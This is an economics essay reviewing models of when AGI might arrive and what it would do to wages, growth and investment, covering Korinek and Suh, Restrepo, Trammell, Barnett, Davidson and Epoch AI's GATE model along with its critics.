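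The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, and the frontier agents would add 4 to 20 percent to their total working hours. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, labour would still receive 83 to 96 percent of income under Restrepo's formula. With DeepSeek's cheaper model, labour's share would be about 30 percent. Compute would therefore be scarce if AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and cost as much to run as today's best models, but not if it were as cheap to run as DeepSeek's.

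The scarcity might not last long. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing at that rate after 2027, frontier agents would match the working hours of every worker in the world one to two years later. That assumes the best models don't need more compute per agent, but so far they have tended to need more.

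Hours are a poor measure of work, though. If agents generally worked six times as fast as people, the low end of the range for Opus 4.7, the frontier agents would do the work of 840 million to 4.2 billion people. But few jobs suit a model as well as programming does, and none of these agents can do manual work such as bricklaying. Construction delays may also keep chips out of service, and AI companies use many of their chips for training and research. If only a fifth of the capacity served paying customers, it would supply as many hours as 28 million to 140 million full-time workers.

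Li and Bye calculate that even this fifth would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the leading companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand for agents grows much faster than it has recently, sellers will have to cut prices to keep the chips in use. Lower prices would bring forward the break-even point for any work that models can already do reliably.

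## What happens to wages if AGI arrives in five years rather than twenty?

Korinek and Suh treat wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation, so knowing when AI becomes cheaper than a worker isn't enough to predict what the worker will earn afterwards. Automation leaves people with fewer tasks, which pushes wages down, while new capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, which pushes wages up. The sooner AGI arrives, the less time there is to build the capital that would support wages.

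In their version of the task model, a task's difficulty is the compute a machine needs to do it. Adding up a column of numbers needs almost none, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot, although people find it easy. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines can never do all of them, but if there is a limit, perhaps because brains have finite computing power, AGI arrives on a definite date.

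If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, labour stays scarce as long as

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where *K* is capital and *L* is the number of workers. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, this takes more than 4 units of capital per worker. At 90 percent it takes more than 9, and at 99 percent more than 99. While labour is scarce, people do only the tasks that machines can't, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. If capital falls behind, there are too many workers for the remaining human tasks, and some have to work alongside machines on automated ones. A worker then earns exactly what a unit of capital earns. Wages can therefore collapse before AGI arrives.

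### The four simulations

The simulations start with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per worker. General productivity *A* and the elasticity of substitution are both 0.5. With these values, output per worker is 2.14 and the wage is 1.40, or 66 percent of output. Once labour stops being scarce, the wage equals *A*, so it falls 64 percent to 0.5.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
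|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise about 2 percent a year, like output |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse after about year 14 |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks by year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

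Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, gave each of the first three scenarios more than a 10 percent chance.

After AGI, the economy's long-run growth rate is

$$g = \frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5-0.04-0.1}{2} = 0.18$$

Here ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and η measures risk aversion, which in this model also makes households reluctant to postpone consumption. The formula does not include the arrival date, so growth settles at 18 percent a year whether AGI takes five years or twenty. The date only determines when growth takes off and how much capital exists by then. If one economy starts growing at 18 percent fifteen years before another, and the other grows at 2 percent in the meantime, the first will be roughly ten times as large when the second takes off. Sustaining 18 percent growth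 also requires households to save 56 percent of output, which is a very high rate.

### Why five years is too short

The share of tasks that machines can do rises by about 8 percentage points a year on the fast AGI path and 2 on the slow one. It reaches 76 percent after two years on the fast path and after eight on the slow one. If capital has not grown by then, the wage is 0.83 on both paths. Keeping the wage at 1.40 would take about 50 percent more capital than at the start. Capital would have to grow 22 percent a year on the fast path, with about 60 percent of output invested, but only 5 percent a year on the slow path, with about 30 percent invested.

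With no new capital, wages on the fast path would fall to 0.5 after 2.7 years. In the simulation, where households save, this takes about three years, so saving barely delays the collapse. On the slow path, wages can't fall that far before year 11, even with no new capital. If they stay near 1.40 until year 14, a worker on the fast path earns about 0.9 a year less for eleven years, a total loss of seven years' pay at the starting wage.

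Korinek and Suh also work out how fast automation can go without eventually ruining wages when human tasks have no maximum complexity. What matters is the percentage of the *remaining* human tasks that machines take over each year. Up to 9 percent, faster automation is good for workers, and wages grow at twice its pace: 10 percent a year if machines take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks, and 18 percent if they take over 9. Above 9 percent, capital can't keep up, and wage growth slows. It is only 6 percent when machines take over 15 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 percent, wages fall to 0.5 and stay there. (For the range between 9 and 18 percent, the paper gives labour's share of income as approaching one. This must be a slip, because wages there grow more slowly than output and the share falls towards zero.)

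In the paper's first version, wages rise if the tail of complex tasks is thick enough. In the NBER edition, Korinek and Suh instead say that automation must be slow enough, which is easier to compare with a forecast. The five-year path starts by automating 20 percent of the remaining tasks a year, already above the upper threshold of 18 percent. The twenty-year path starts at 5 percent and passes that threshold only after about 14 years, when few human tasks remain.

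The five-year simulation may still be too extreme for early AGI, because it assumes machines can also do physical work. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects robots that can do everything people do to take longer than five years. If AGI arrives soon and does only cognitive work, the burst scenario is probably a better guide. In that scenario, wages collapse as office workers crowd into the remaining jobs, then recover as the economy builds enough capital to make physical labour scarce. But the simulated recovery lasts because some tasks are never automated, so capable robots would end it.

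The basic model also makes the collapse too quick because it assumes that any capital can do any automated task, when a railway, for example, can't be turned into a data centre. In an extension, Korinek and Suh assume that newly automated tasks need compute that doesn't exist yet. At first, people keep doing those tasks at the old wage. Wages then fall as companies install chips, until machines do all the newly automated tasks, and rise again as further investment makes the remaining human work more valuable. The chip shortage of 2026 would therefore slow the fall in wages if AGI arrived soon.

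### How far would wages fall?

The drop from 1.40 to 0.5 is much less certain than the direction of the race. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of the wage floor misguided, because data about today's economy can't determine what a worker will be worth once machines can do everything. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the method.

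These results depend heavily on *A*. Its value of 0.5 means that after full automation, a unit of capital produces half its own value every year. If it produces only 0.3, and the model is adjusted to keep today's output, capital and wages the same, long-run growth is 8 percent instead of 18, and wages fall 35 percent instead of 64. The high growth and most of the fall in wages come from the same assumption, so an economist who doubts one should also doubt the other.

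In Trammell's own model, the price of a machine worker determines where wages end up. Suppose each worker uses $100,000 of equipment, and a third of income goes to capital. Robots need equipment too. If a robot that can replace a worker costs $200,000, wages end up where they started. If it costs $25,000, companies build so many that each worker, human or robot, has only $12,500 of equipment, and wages halve. If it costs $1.6 million, nobody builds one until human workers have $800,000 of equipment each, by which time wages have doubled. The price of compute therefore matters for wages after automation as well as for the break-even point. Expensive AGI delays automation but leaves people with higher wages once automation is complete.

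Wages can fall even if robots are expensive, because investors may move capital into production that needs no workers. In another of Trammell's examples, some production uses only machines and the rest uses both machines and workers. If machine-only production becomes four times as productive, investors withdraw seven eighths of the equipment that people work with, and wages halve (again assuming that capital earns a third of the income in production that employs people). Better tools for workers could offset this, so the outcome depends on which kind of technology improves faster.

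### Restrepo's no-AGI zone

Restrepo seems to prove the opposite of a wage collapse. In Restrepo's model, total wages after AGI can never be lower than they were before it:

$$W_t \geq W_{\text{pre-AGI}}$$

In the proof, 1 percent of workers, with a representative mix of skills, move to a zone without AGI and work exactly as people did before it. They would produce 1 percent of the old economy's output. Labour was that economy's only input, so all its output went to wages, and the group would earn what it used to earn. The AGI economy would lose what the group was producing there, which in a competitive market equals the group's current wages. If those wages were lower than the old ones, the move would raise total output. But output in a competitive economy is already as large as possible, so the group's wages can't be lower than they were before AGI. The result holds for workers as a group,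 and people with particular skills can still lose.

The argument fails if the people in the zone also need something that the AGI economy wants. In Korinek and Suh's example, a worker in the zone with the original 4.6 units of capital would still produce 2.14. But each unit can now earn 0.5 outside, so renting them would cost 2.30, more than the worker produces. The worker does best by renting 1.55 units, producing 1.28 and keeping 0.5 after rent. That equals the wage outside the zone, so the worker gains nothing by moving there.

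Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails when other resources are scarce, but thinks the harm to workers would be limited, partly because AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the combined income from labour and those other resources would rise, and people own the resources as well as their labour.

People don't own capital equally. If full automation came overnight in Korinek and Suh's economy, output per worker would rise from 2.14 to 2.80. Someone with the average amount of capital would be 31 percent better off, and someone with none would lose 64 percent of their income. To break even, a worker would need about 58 percent of the average holding, and the typical American household owns much less than that. Korinek and Suh's model can't show this conflict because a single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work, so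 a wage collapse doesn't make it poorer.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, goes further than Korinek and Suh. Barnett guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below what a person needs to survive before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. The argument starts from a standard formula for the wage:

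$$w = a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}$$

AGI that can replace any worker acts like an increase in the workforce, *L*. If *a* is two thirds and *b* is one third, a tenfold increase in *L* with no new factories or roads cuts wages by 54 percent. Companies can probably add AGI workers as fast as they can buy chips, whereas doubling the American railway network would take many years of planning and permits.

Given time, factories and roads can expand to match the growth in workers. If land is ignored, wages return to where they were once workers and capital have both grown tenfold. But land is harder to expand. If land earns 10 percent of income, labour 60 percent and capital 30 percent, a tenfold increase in workers and capital lowers wages by 21 percent, and a thousandfold increase halves them. On these assumptions, technology would only have to double productivity to make up for a thousand times as many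 workers, so scarcity of land alone is unlikely to push wages below subsistence soon. Wages would fall further if other inputs were poor substitutes for land.

Barnett accepts that technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI, since AGI would also do research, but is pessimistic about the very long run. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so innovation must eventually run out. After that, every additional AGI makes land and energy scarcer. If all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people would starve and labour would become scarce again. With AGI, wages could fall to the cost of powering a machine worker, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

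The best-known reply to the worry that AGI will make labour worthless is comparative advantage. Even if AGI is better at everything, people can specialise in what they are least bad at and trade. Barnett answers that this guarantees some gain from trade but does not guarantee a wage that buys enough food. A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* makes the same point about the present, noting that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) addresses another common objection, that horses also had a comparative advantage over engines, yet their numbers collapsed.

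A stronger reply is that workers have always competed with perfect substitutes, namely other people, and wages still rose over the past two centuries because capital and technology grew faster than the population. So we shouldn't assume that more workers always mean lower wages. But human populations grow by a few percent a year at most, whereas Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year. Technology and other capital would have to grow far faster than they ever have for wages to rise as they did before.

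AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) points out that prices fall along with pay. A shoemaker who competes with machines earns less for each pair, but machines make everything else cheaper too, so an hour's work might still buy more than before. This holds for shoes and software, but not for food if data centres push up the price of farmland, a possibility that worries Barnett.

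Low wages also need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse under full automation but most people to be much better off, because they also have income from other sources, such as investments. This is plausible for people who own investments, but everyone else would depend on governments or charity.

Scarce resources could make the arrival date less important for workers than the simulations suggest. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even with business-as-usual automation. Wages eventually fall to 0.14. That version leaves out technological progress, which could reverse the fall. If general productivity doesn't depend on a scarce resource, a wage of 0.5 takes 52 years to return to 1.40 with productivity growth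 of 2 percent a year, and 11 years with growth of 10 percent. Korinek and Suh also find that automating research could make productivity and wages grow faster and faster, but they don't combine this with scarce minerals, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

### Slowing automation down

If automation is fast enough to sharply reduce wages, a government could slow it. In Korinek and Suh's model, long-run wage growth is highest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The twenty-year path stays behind that steady pace until about year 14, so a cap at that rate would have no effect before then. On the five-year path, the cap would slow automation from the first year. Early AGI therefore leaves much less time to pass a law and build an agency to enforce it.

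With the limit on automation, wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but the economy eventually forgoes almost all of what full automation could have produced. A government that could tax some of that output and share it out would do better by letting automation proceed. The limit makes more sense if workers have no other way of getting a share.

Slowing automation temporarily may also be worthwhile even without AGI. *Slowing down automation may have economic benefits* (Olson, 2022) describes research by economists at Dartmouth and MIT who concluded that automation should proceed at half its speed, because firms ignore its effects on their workers. Workers who lose their jobs need money while they retrain and may not be able to borrow it. AI Frontiers recounts that in England in 1830, threshing machines quickly took away farm labourers' winter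 work, and the labourers rioted and destroyed the machines. Riots were rare or absent in areas with other jobs.

Society could permanently reserve some jobs for people instead of slowing all automation. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If 10 percent of tasks stay human forever, their formulas imply that wages eventually settle at about 13.7, nearly ten times the starting level, because the human tasks stay scarce while everything else becomes abundant. But this works only once there are more than 9 units of capital per worker, about twice the starting amount. If machines take over the other 90 percent of tasks within a few years, wages still collapse before they rise.

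These high wages last only if the reserved tasks are essential to the economy and nobody is allowed to automate them. Restrepo expects much of the work left to people to be inessential, and pay for that work can't rise above the cost of the compute that could do it instead. A law against AI judges would remove that limit, but the law might not last. Korinek and Suh note that leaving verdicts to people could become hard to defend if machines were demonstrably fairer, and that robots may become so lifelike that people can't tell whether a priest is human.

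Customers might also prefer to pay for human work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that even then, labour's share of income will probably approach zero, though wages could rise in absolute terms. Even if the share stays higher, most of it might go to a few top entertainers. Korinek and Suh get a similar result when they assume that workers differ in skill and human tasks have no maximum complexity. In this case, a shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks earn more and more, while everyone else's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

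## What changes when spending on compute decides the arrival date?

In Korinek and Suh's simulations the arrival date is fixed in advance, so building more data centres can't bring AGI forward. In other models the date depends on investment. Investors buy compute, more compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for still more compute. Anything that changes what investors expect to earn, such as a tax or a loss of confidence, can move the date.

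Extra spending brings the arrival date forward by less when effective compute is already growing quickly. If effective compute triples every year, permanently doubling the budget for the largest training run brings any given target forward by about seven and a half months. If it grows tenfold a year, the same doubling brings the target forward by less than four months.

### Davidson's takeoff model

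Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built an early model of this kind. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first.

A simple calculation, in which people invest more and more but AI does none of the work, gave an estimate of about eight years. Modelling the bottlenecks in investment more carefully raised this to twelve. Davidson then included partly capable AI helping with chip and software research and adding to GDP, which cut the estimate to five years. Allowing for uncertainty about the inputs gave a median of three years.

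Davidson used the same range of compute requirements for AGI as Cotra's biological anchors, but got a median arrival date of 2043 instead of 2053. Larger training budgets and AI's contribution to research explain much of the difference. In the model, people can also use spare chips to run weaker AI for longer, which can partly make up for its lower ability.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson reports that if AI takes two years less to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to being able to do all of them, AGI arrives three years later, assuming it is equally hard to build in both cases. The shorter period means that the 20 percent milestone is closer to AGI in difficulty, so it arrives later, as do the investment boom and automated research that follow it.

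The date still depends heavily on the compute requirement, which nobody can measure. *Takeoff speeds update* reran the model with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and with AGI needing about $10^{32}$ operations instead of $10^{36}$. Together, these changes moved the forecast for full automation more than a decade earlier, to around 2030.

### How GATE turns money into compute

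Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) adds a similar loop to a standard model of economic growth. A social planner, an imaginary single decision-maker, runs the world economy to maximize the value households get from consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, and research into better chips and software. The planner also decides how much compute to use for training new models and how much for running them.

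The first of the model's three modules converts spending into effective compute. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware improves only chips bought later. Extra research money has a weak effect on either. With the default settings in *GATE*, spending ten times as much on software research speeds up software progress by only 38 percent.

GATE also makes it expensive to buy chips in a hurry, through an adjustment cost:

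$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi\,a\,H}\left[\left(1+\frac{a\,H\,I_q}{Q}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

Here *Q* is the existing stock of compute, *H* is how much compute a dollar buys at list price, $I_q$ is the list price of the new chips, and $I_Q$ is their full cost to the economy. By default, χ is 4 and *a* is two years. With these values, adding a tenth to the stock in a year costs 34 percent more than list price, and adding chips at a yearly rate equal to the whole existing stock costs ten times list price.

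These costs look too high. Emberson estimates that AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By this formula, that growth would imply that the new chips cost about twenty times their list price, and there is no sign that buyers paid anything like that. GATE therefore probably understates how quickly money can buy compute.

### From compute to automated tasks

The second module has a curve that gives the share of tasks AI can do, *f*, for a given amount of effective compute, *C*:

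$$f(C)=f_0+(1-f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10}C-(\log_{10}T-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

The curve has three parameters. The parameter $f_0$ is the share that machines can do at the start, *T* is the effective compute needed for full automation, and Δ is the number of orders of magnitude over which automation proceeds. The share stays at $f_0$ until compute comes within Δ orders of magnitude of *T*, and it is 100 percent once compute reaches *T*.

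Suppose machines can do 10 percent of tasks at the start and the gap is five orders of magnitude. Each tenfold rise in effective compute then automates another 18 percent of all tasks. Crossing the gap takes 5 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about 10.5 years if it grows threefold.

By default, GATE starts with 10 percent of tasks automated and sets the requirement for full automation at $10^{36.5}$ operations, a figure based on Cotra's anchors. Going from 10 percent to full automation takes just under six orders of magnitude more compute, so each tenfold increase automates about another 15 percent of tasks. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about $5\times10^{25}$ operations, nearly eleven orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Letting a model reason for longer can substitute for up to 2.5 of those orders of magnitude, leaving 8.3. Full automation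 would then arrive in late 2032 at the 12-fold annual growth in *Takeoff speeds update*, or in late 2045 at 2.5-fold growth.

GATE's planner can go faster than either. The default settings give the world about $10^{28}$ operations a year for running AI in 2025, which is 200 times the size of the largest training run. If the planner used a whole year of that compute to train one AI model, it would cover 2.3 of the 8.3 orders of magnitude without buying more chips, and would bring AI almost exactly to the point where new automation begins. In reality, those chips belong to competing companies that are using them to serve customers. An economic model with one owner for all the world's chips will therefore tend to give dates that are too early.

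### Digital workers

Once AI can do a task, GATE counts how many people's worth of work the available compute can supply:

$$N_i = \frac{C_i}{R_i}$$

$C_i$ is the compute that the planner gives to task *i*, and $R_i$ is the compute needed to match one person's work on that task for a year. Epoch calls $N_i$ the number of digital workers. The easiest tasks need $10^{15}$ operations a year per worker, an estimate based on software that reads printed characters. The hardest need $10^{24}$, based loosely on the human brain. The $10^{28}$ operations available in 2025 could supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest tasks but only ten thousand for the hardest, if AI could do them.

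Training a larger model can make digital workers cheaper. If a task requires a model trained on ten times as much compute as the largest one available, the available model can still do it by reasoning for longer, but each digital worker then needs 100 times as much compute. The planner has to choose between spending once on more training and spending repeatedly on more inference.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, found this trade-off unclear because companies usually charge more per token for their largest models. The trade-off makes sense if the larger model needs far fewer tokens to finish a difficult job.

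### Why growth takes off at 30 percent

In the third module, people and digital workers do tasks, and their combined work is used with ordinary capital to produce output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, so tasks that only people can do limit how much the other tasks can add to output. By default, people who lose a task to AI move immediately to the remaining tasks, but in an alternative setting they can never change tasks.

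If AI can do practically unlimited amounts of every automated task and ordinary capital stays the same, output in GATE is proportional to $(1-f)^{-1.65}$ when workers can move between tasks and to $(1-f)^{-1}$ when they can't, where $f$ is the share of tasks automated. Raising that share from 10 to 30 percent increases output by 51 percent in the first case and 29 percent in the second. Going from 30 to 50 percent increases it by more, 74 and 40 percent, because fewer tasks are left to limit output.

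Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, a result that surprised even them. If the 51 percent gain in output from moving from 10 to 30 percent of tasks takes two years, output grows 23 percent a year. If it takes ten, growth is 4.2 percent a year. Fast growth at this stage comes from the speed of automation, so an economist who expects AI to spread slowly can accept the production side of the model and still forecast modest growth.

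Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These percentages measure capability and leave out the time firms need to reorganise around AI.

### What the default run predicted

With the default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output, and the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027. The planner spends this much because full automation would let AI do all the work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. Reaching full automation even a year sooner can justify giving up a great deal of consumption now.

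Actual investment has been far below $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho compare that figure with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to their Stargate data centres, which is a fiftieth as much. In the United States, AI investment had reached only 1.4 percent of GDP by early 2026. With 2027 about to begin, growth of 23 percent looks unattainable.

Potlogea and Ho had already called the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put its chances at around one in a thousand in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They pointed out that such growth would require large gains almost everywhere, including in mining by hand and in cleaning. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts meant to show broad patterns, not as its own predictions.

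GATE's prediction of $25 trillion of investment in 2025 failed, which is good evidence that its planner doesn't describe how the world spends money. This is much weaker evidence against the rest of the model, because the forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 depended on that investment. Without it, slow growth doesn't show whether compute automates tasks as quickly as GATE assumes.

Potlogea and Ho think the gap should make people somewhat more inclined to believe that the world is investing too little in AI. This inference seems weak, because investors may have seen something that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho list several possibilities, including future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits and the unknown cost of robots. GATE assumes that software can do physical work without robots, but part of the payoff that justifies the $25 trillion would also require spending on robots.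 *GATE* acknowledges that this assumption leads to some unrealistic predictions.

GATE may also exaggerate how much the date depends on spending, because it starts with software efficiency growing only 70 percent a year. Ho and colleagues later estimated about sixfold a year. At that pace, software alone would cross a gap of six orders of magnitude in under eight years if it never hit a limit. GATE does limit software efficiency to either 10,000 or 100,000 times the 2025 level (the paper gives both figures), which sixfold annual growth would reach in five to six and a half years. Investors who spend far less than GATE's planner may therefore face a shorter delay than the model implies.

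Other models give a different pattern of investment. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a model of the economy and the climate. If AI only speeds up innovation, the best share of output to invest in it falls over time because new ideas get harder to find. If AI only automates tasks, the best share generally rises because the benefits build up gradually. With both effects, investment first falls and later rises. The early rush of spending in GATE therefore comes from its assumptions about automation and is not a general result about AI.

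### Investors who doubt that AGI is possible

The default planner knows exactly how much compute full automation takes. Real investors don't, so GATE has an optional setting in which the planner considers several automation curves. All of them are identical at first, but only one reaches 100 percent, and each of the others flattens out at some lower share of tasks. The planner gives each curve $f_i$ a probability $G(f_i)$ and chooses the investment plan *x* with the highest expected value:

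$$\max_x \sum_i G(f_i)\,U(x,f_i)$$

*U* is the value to households of following plan *x* if curve $f_i$ is true. Heavy spending pays off well if full automation is possible, but much of the new hardware is wasted if progress stops at 30 percent.

Potlogea and Ho modelled a 50 percent chance that AI would stall after automating 30 percent of tasks. They also cut the apparent return on research tenfold, since a company that makes a discovery usually captures only part of its value. Together, the changes reduced initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. The lower return on research had barely any effect by itself, so the chance of AI stalling accounts for most of the fall. Investment remains huge because even a 50 percent chance of automating $50 trillion of work a year is worth a lot.

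Pessimism about AGI is partly self-fulfilling, because investors who doubt that it is possible spend less on it, which leads to fewer chips, smaller training runs and a later arrival. For example, if doubt slowed the growth of effective compute from tenfold to fivefold a year, closing a 100,000-fold gap would take 7.2 years instead of 5.

The planner's doubt is resolved in an artificial way. The curves are identical up to 30 percent, so nothing before then can change the planner's mind, and once AI passes 30 percent, the planner becomes certain that full automation is possible. Real investors can change their minds with every new AI model or disappointing sales report, so their spending should respond earlier and more gradually.

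Epoch also made full automation possible in every run, so the planner's doubts about it are always mistaken. GATE can therefore show how much the world loses if investors are too cautious, but not how much investors would lose by spending trillions on an AGI that never comes. A policymaker worried about an investment bubble would need the second figure.

When Potlogea and Ho combined doubt, lower returns on research, and workers who can't change tasks, growth still reached 12 percent a year by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and passed 30 percent around full automation. They take this as a sign that the result is robust. It is robust to these three changes, but none of them changes the curve that relates compute to automation.

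### What the critics say

Benzell and Fradkin mainly criticize that curve. They would have liked less detail about chips and more thought about how computing turns into automated jobs, since everything later in the model depends on that step. Benzell also said he had no idea where the starting figure of 10 percent automated came from. The paper does support it with the share of world output that goes to computing and an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo of how far automation changed the tasks people did between 1987 and 2017. But both concern past automation, and neither shows how many more tasks the next tenfold rise in compute will automate.

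Benzell and Golub also questioned GATE's use of a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. Benzell wondered how anyone would begin to estimate it for trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Golub thinks the elasticity should change over time, because AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, then later manage or replace them. If so, GATE could be about right for the early years and still be wrong for later ones. Potlogea and Ho reply that much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration in the model, which answers the concern about the elasticity's size but not the concern that it changes.

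Golub also wanted a fuller account of what happens when new tasks appear. If people keep finding new work that AI can't yet do, the share of tasks automated rises more slowly than the curve implies, and full automation may be repeatedly delayed. Epoch accepts that a fixed list of tasks is a serious simplification and says it hopes to add new tasks in a later version.

Golub's most useful suggestion for anyone interested in dates is to add taxes and subsidies to GATE and see how far each would shift the path of AI. GATE has a planner decide how much to invest. Competing companies might invest less than the planner would, because rivals copy their discoveries, or more, because each hopes to win a monopoly. They also ignore risks that fall on everyone else, so a slower pace than the planner's could be better for society. Epoch chose a planner to avoid guessing how AI markets will work, but this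 means GATE produces no wages or interest rates, so it can't be used to predict what would happen to workers along the way.

Despite these objections, Golub thought the paper could appear in a leading economics journal. He singled out its way of separating hardware from software, which as far as he knew no earlier model had used.

### The missing loop

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks automation happens far too slowly in GATE. In a review for Epoch, he argued that the model in effect ignores AI that is better or faster than people at research, which he considers a fatal flaw. When he ran the version at the 95th percentile, near the fast end of the range Epoch considers plausible, automation still came more slowly than in his own median forecast.

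GATE includes research on chips and software, but the pace of that research depends on how much the planner spends, not on how capable AI has become. General productivity stays constant, so AI can't speed up science in other fields either. Epoch's explanation is partly practical. If AI improved technology in general, growth could accelerate without limit, and the method that finds the planner's best choices would stop working. Potlogea and Ho also point out that other critics find GATE much too aggressive, but criticism from both sides doesn't show that the model is about right, because the two groups object to different parts of it.

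Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the missing loop directly, alongside the one in which higher output pays for more compute. In their basic version, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating with no increase in staff or compute if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

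*A* is the efficiency of algorithms, $\dot A$ is its improvement per year, and *C* is AI capability. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in its first subscript when the second rises by 1 percent. The first term measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. In most industries it is well below one, because good ideas get harder to find. The second term is the strength of the feedback loop through AI, which has to make up the gap between the first term and one.

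Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress can keep accelerating without more people and chips only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they use to measure capability, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and that this figure is growing. If the index rises 15 points in a year, 9 percent per point makes researchers 3.6 times as productive, which is a very large gain but less than the 8.1 times that 15 percent per point would produce.

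The 9 percent figure is a rough estimate based on how much engineers say AI speeds them up. METR's experiment found much smaller gains than the staff surveys did, so the true number may be lower. As long as it stays below the threshold, spending on compute continues to strongly influence the arrival date. If it rises above the threshold, AI research could accelerate even if investors stopped adding chips, and a fall in investment would delay AGI much less.

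## How much do forecasts for 2030 change with the assumed pace of AI?

Forecasts that assume different rates of AI progress usually differ in other ways too, so comparing GATE with a cautious forecast doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the assumed pace of AI. Economists can isolate the effect of that assumption by changing only the pace of AI in a formula or model, or by asking the same people to forecast the economy under slow and rapid AI progress.

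### The same formula with different inputs

Acemoglu's forecast and the higher one by Aghion and Bunel, both from 2024, come from the same formula. It applies Hulten's theorem, by which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of spending:

$$\text{productivity gain} = E \times R \times S \times \lambda$$

*E* is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, *R* is the share of those tasks that are worth automating, *S* is the average cost saving, and λ is labour's share of the value added. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the values each paper used.

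| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect (*E*) | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of them worth automating (*R*) | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving (*S*) | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share (λ) | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10** |

The tenfold gap comes from three fairly ordinary disagreements over inputs, whose effects multiply. If Acemoglu used only the higher value of *E*, the gain would be 2.0 percent. With only the higher *R* it would be 1.4 percent, and with only the higher *S*, 1.0 percent.

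*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) attributes Acemoglu's low result to a judgment that most exposed tasks either have little value or can't be done reliably by AI. It puts Aghion and Bunel's range at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on the inputs.

Neither calculation includes a date for AGI, but assuming one would change the inputs. *E* rises as AI learns to do more, while *R* and *S* rise as compute gets cheaper. Acemoglu's 23 percent matches the share that MIT researchers found for single-purpose computer vision systems. If every exposed task were worth automating, Acemoglu's other inputs would give a gain of 2.9 percent over ten years. That is more than four times the original figure but still small, because only a fifth of the economy is exposed.

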